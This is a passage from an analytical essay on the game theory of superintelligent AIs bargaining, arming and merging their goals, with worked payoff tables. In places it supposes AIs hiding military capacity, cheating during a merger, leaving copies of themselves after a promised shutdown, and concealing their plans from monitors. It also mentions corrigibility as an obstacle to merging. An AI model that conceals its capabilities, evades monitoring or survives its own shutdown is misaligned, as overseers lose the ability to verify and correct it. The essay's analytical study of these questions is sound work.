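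If all three AIs merged at once, each would get 100. But if two merge first and their successor then merges with the outsider on equal terms, the outsider gets 150 and the other two get 75 each. Each AI would therefore rather join last, which gives it a reason to delay and perhaps to arm in the meantime. This reason disappears if the merged AI is twice as strong as the outsider when they have equal guns, because it then gets two thirds of the prize, leaving the outsider with 100.

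Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that if groups of people could commit in advance to a rule for sharing what they win, larger groups would mean less severe conflict, and a single group of everyone would then be best. But if groups have to spend resources managing their own disputes, a single group is generally no longer the most efficient. The main advantage of a true merger of goals over an alliance is that it would avoid those internal disputes.

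### Agreeing about a race that never happens

Two AIs can base merger terms on a hypothetical arms race only if they predict the same result. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* argues that agents who maximise expected value end up with wasteful outcomes only under certain conditions, such as when an agent has private information it has reason to hide, as in Fearon's account of war.

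The $100 example shows how perfectly rational agents can then fight. Suppose there is a one in five chance that A has a secret weapon that would win it three wars in four. B doesn't know whether A has the weapon, and B can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. War costs each side $20, so fighting is worth $55 to A with the weapon and $30 without it. If B offers $55, A always accepts and B keeps $45. If B offers $30, it keeps $70 four times in five and gets $5 from a war the rest of the time, for an average of $57. B therefore makes the lower offer, and they fight one time in five.

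A might not want to show B the weapon, since B could then learn how to counter it. Under a proposal in one comment in the LessWrong exchange, B first commits to giving A a larger share if an inspection confirms the weapon, and A then allows the inspection. If B's promise follows the split-the-surplus rule, A gets $75 and B gets $25, compared with $55 and $5 from war.

Other comments raise two problems. Just telling B that there is something to inspect gives B useful information. The secret advantage might also be a way to break commitments, in which case the deal that is supposed to reward A for revealing it would not be secure.

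Secrecy may collapse anyway if AIs can prove how strong they are. The strongest AIs would do so to get better terms. Rivals would then infer that any AI that stayed silent was not among the strongest, so the next strongest would prove their strength too, and so on down to the weakest. Game theorists call this unravelling. It can fail when strength is hard to prove. For example, a rival with strong reasons to think an AI was weak might attribute that AI's win in a small war game to luck.

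If the AIs settle based on a hypothetical arms race, each has to prove what it could build. The most convincing proof may be to build part of it, which would use some of the resources the AIs hoped to save.

Another suggestion is that AIs that disagree could hold a war in 1 per cent of the universe, or a simulated war, and commit to accepting the outcome. A small war would avoid most of the destruction but not necessarily the arming. If the small war decided who got a fixed prize of 200, with m = 1, each AI would build about 50 guns, the same number as for a full war that destroyed almost nothing. A simulated war would need no real guns, but the AIs would first have to agree on the forces and technology to put into the simulation, which may be what they disagree about.

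Even AIs that shared all their information could disagree if they started from different assumptions. Rivals with different forecasts can sometimes bet on them, with each taking more of the prize if its own forecast comes true. But they can't settle a bet on how an arms race would have gone if the race never happens.

### Handing over control

One comment describes a merger in four steps:

1. The AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI.
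2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original AIs shut down, and the joint AI pursues their combined goals.

According to this comment, neither AI has to prove that it is rational, because they can design the process so that any deviation helps the other side. Suppose that each AI controls 50 units of military capacity and they transfer it in equal steps. If one cheats, the joint AI sides with the other. With m = 1, the cheater's chances are:

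| Units each has transferred | Cheater's capacity | Capacity against it | Cheater's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 20 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 40 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Even at the start, when cheating is most attractive, it is no better than never having made the deal. An AI that secretly kept an extra 20 units and attacked at the end would win only one time in six. The danger is greater if an AI can hide much more than that, or can tamper with the joint AI's design. Shutting down the originals also proves little if one has left copies of itself elsewhere.

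The AIs must also be careful about how they combine their goals. Suppose that each unit of matter can become one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that the joint AI maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks. Every unit is worth more as a paperclip, so the joint AI makes no thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI would do better to fight a war, which it has a 40 per cent chance of winning. To get a 60–40 deal, the AIs could fix the shares of matter, or draw lots with a 60 per cent chance that the joint AI makes paperclips. A weighted sum works only if each goal has diminishing returns, so that the joint AI makes some of both.

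*Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that trusting another AI is hard for the same reason as trusting one's own successor: an AI can't fully understand an agent as powerful and complex as itself. In a merger, each AI has to trust its rival during the transfer and the successor afterwards. A related post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, sketches a rule for a simple setting, under which a program accepts a successor that provably won't lose in fewer steps than the program itself would. Proving that a joint superintelligence would divide a galaxy as agreed would require much more.

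AIs that could not merge safely might stay separate and rely on programs that read each other's code. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses such programs. AIs that relied on them would also risk racing to commit first.

Some AIs might be unable to merge. An AI is corrigible if it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible in the same way. Issawiki adds that AIs that start with different ways of making decisions may still differ after modifying themselves extensively, so some superintelligences might not make value handshakes.

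A superintelligence would not necessarily act as a single agent. One commenter notes that Fearon treats each state as one actor, whereas in real states the people who choose war may take most of the gains and leave others with the losses. Parts of an AI could also have conflicting interests. A subsystem responsible for defence might keep arming because a merger would leave it with nothing to do.

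Present AI systems offer only indirect evidence about whether rivals could check each other. Language models did fairly well at applying plain-English strategies in Glass's 2026 experiment and at predicting short programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests, but each text or program was the entire strategy. A language model's own behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training, so an outside monitor who reads its stated plan cannot be sure the model will follow it. Superintelligences might be much better at analysing such systems, or might rebuild themselves to be easier to check. They might also be much better at concealment, and tests on current models cannot show whether their ability to analyse rivals would exceed their rivals' ability to conceal.

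### When real arms set the weights

Suppose the AIs can merge safely, but the weights depend on the arms each has when they merge. This illustration builds on Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models of a fixed prize. The prize is 200 in each of two periods, φ is 0.5, m is 1, and the AIs care equally about both periods (λ = 1). They use the split-the-surplus rule for every deal.

Without a merger, the rivals need a new deal in each of the two periods. If a fight would decide only that period's prize, each rival builds 25 guns per period. If they merge permanently at the start, one deal decides both prizes, so twice as much is at stake and each builds 50 guns beforehand. By merging, they build the second period's guns earlier but do not reduce the total.

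Merging reduces arming if a war in the first period would decide both prizes, as in the model of a war to end arming. In that case, AIs that settled one period at a time would each build 50 guns for the first deal and 25 for the second.

| Arrangement | Guns each, first period | Guns each, second period | Net payoff each over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deals, each fight decides one prize | 25 | 25 | 150 |
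| Separate deals, a first-period fight decides both | 50 | 25 | 125 |
| Permanent merger | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Merging can spare the AIs the arming that would have come afterward, but not the arming beforehand that sets the merger's terms. If they followed Alexander's rule and divided the two prizes in proportion to their odds of winning, each would build 100 guns before merging instead of 50.

The AIs build more guns before merging when the merger decides a longer future. With ten periods, each would build 250 guns under the split-the-surplus rule. AIs deciding the fate of a galaxy would want far more guns than they could build, so they would put all their resources into guns.

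Even so, the loss could be small compared with the prize. If each AI had 100 units of resources and the future was worth 20,000, together they would spend 200 units on guns, equal to 1 per cent of the prize. The loss would be larger if those resources could otherwise have grown, or if the buildup caused a war before the merger.

### When a hypothetical race sets the weights

Suppose that the AIs ignore the guns they have and set the weights by the outcome of a hypothetical arms race. This second illustration uses the guns-versus-butter model, with R = 100 for each side and m = 1. In a real race, each AI would build 50 guns and expect 50 units of butter. If both can see that the race would end in a tie, they can merge on equal terms, build no guns and get 100 units each.

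The predicted result depends on things that an AI can change before the merger, such as its military technology. Suppose that side 1 does research that would give it an advantage at equal guns, raising the contest bias ψ from 0.5 to 0.8. In the hypothetical race, a gun costs each side butter in proportion to its chance of winning that butter. Side 1 is more likely to win, so it would build fewer guns:

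G1/G2 = (1 − p)/p

With the bias, side 1's odds of winning are

p/(1 − p) = [ψ/(1 − ψ)] × G1/G2

Putting the two together gives

[p/(1 − p)]² = ψ/(1 − ψ) = 4, and therefore p = 2/3

The research raises side 1's share of the butter from 1/2 to 2/3 and adds nothing to output. If it uses up resources, it leaves less to divide. Suppose that each side can do such research for 20 units, and that the advantages cancel if both do it. The payoffs after a merger are:

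| | Side 2 does no research | Side 2 does research |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 does no research | 100 each | Side 1 60, side 2 120 |
| Side 1 does research | Side 1 120, side 2 60 | 80 each |

Each side does better by doing the research, whatever the other does, just as each side did better with guns in the $100 example. Both would do it as long as it used up less than 50 units each. If it used up 49, each would end up with 51 units of butter, hardly more than the 50 it would have expected from a real arms race.

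### Predicting the research as well

The AIs could respond by predicting the research too, and setting the weights by what each would have discovered. Competition might then move back another step, to whatever makes an AI good at research, such as its computing power or laboratories. Suppose that, at each step, the ratio of the two sides' spending sets their relative productivity at the next one. The same formulas then give:

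| What the AIs still compete over | Spending per side | Butter per side |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 50 | 50 |
| Research, if they predict the guns | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Research capacity, if they predict the research and the guns | 25 | 75 |
| What determines research capacity, if they predict the rest | 20 | 80 |

Each further prediction reduces the waste because the predicted race partly offsets any advantage. An AI with twice its rival's guns has 2-to-1 odds of winning, but one that has spent twice as much on research has odds of only 1.4 to 1, because its rival would have built more guns in response.

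The waste never quite reaches zero in this pattern, but that again depends on the ratio form. If each side already had the equivalent of 20 units of whatever they still competed over, it would spend 40, 20, 10 and 4 units in the four rows, and nothing one step further back. AIs that could predict several steps might therefore avoid most or all of the waste.

The AIs could also backdate the deal to before either began the research, and set the weights by what each would have agreed to then. If both expected this, later research would not improve either's terms. An AI that did the research anyway might still accept such a deal. With ψ = 0.8 and the resources used for research already deducted from its 100 units, it would get 90 units from an equal split, compared with 60 from a real arms race. But the AIs might disagree about the date, since each would prefer a time when it was ahead.

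Issawiki finds a similar problem in Alexander's suggestion that AIs might choose weights as though they did not know which of them would become powerful. It is unclear which situation should count as the one before they knew. Alexander also suggests that the pact might maximise the total utility of every entity willing to join. Issawiki objects that, if the pact literally counted every entity, those that multiplied fastest would get a larger share. AIs that expected such a rule could compete by copying themselves instead of arming.

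Whether research is worthwhile also depends on what an AI expects of rivals it has not yet met. If they will insist on terms based on the technology each side had at an early date, research done for bargaining is wasted. If they will accept terms based on present technology, an AI that has done no such research will get a smaller share.
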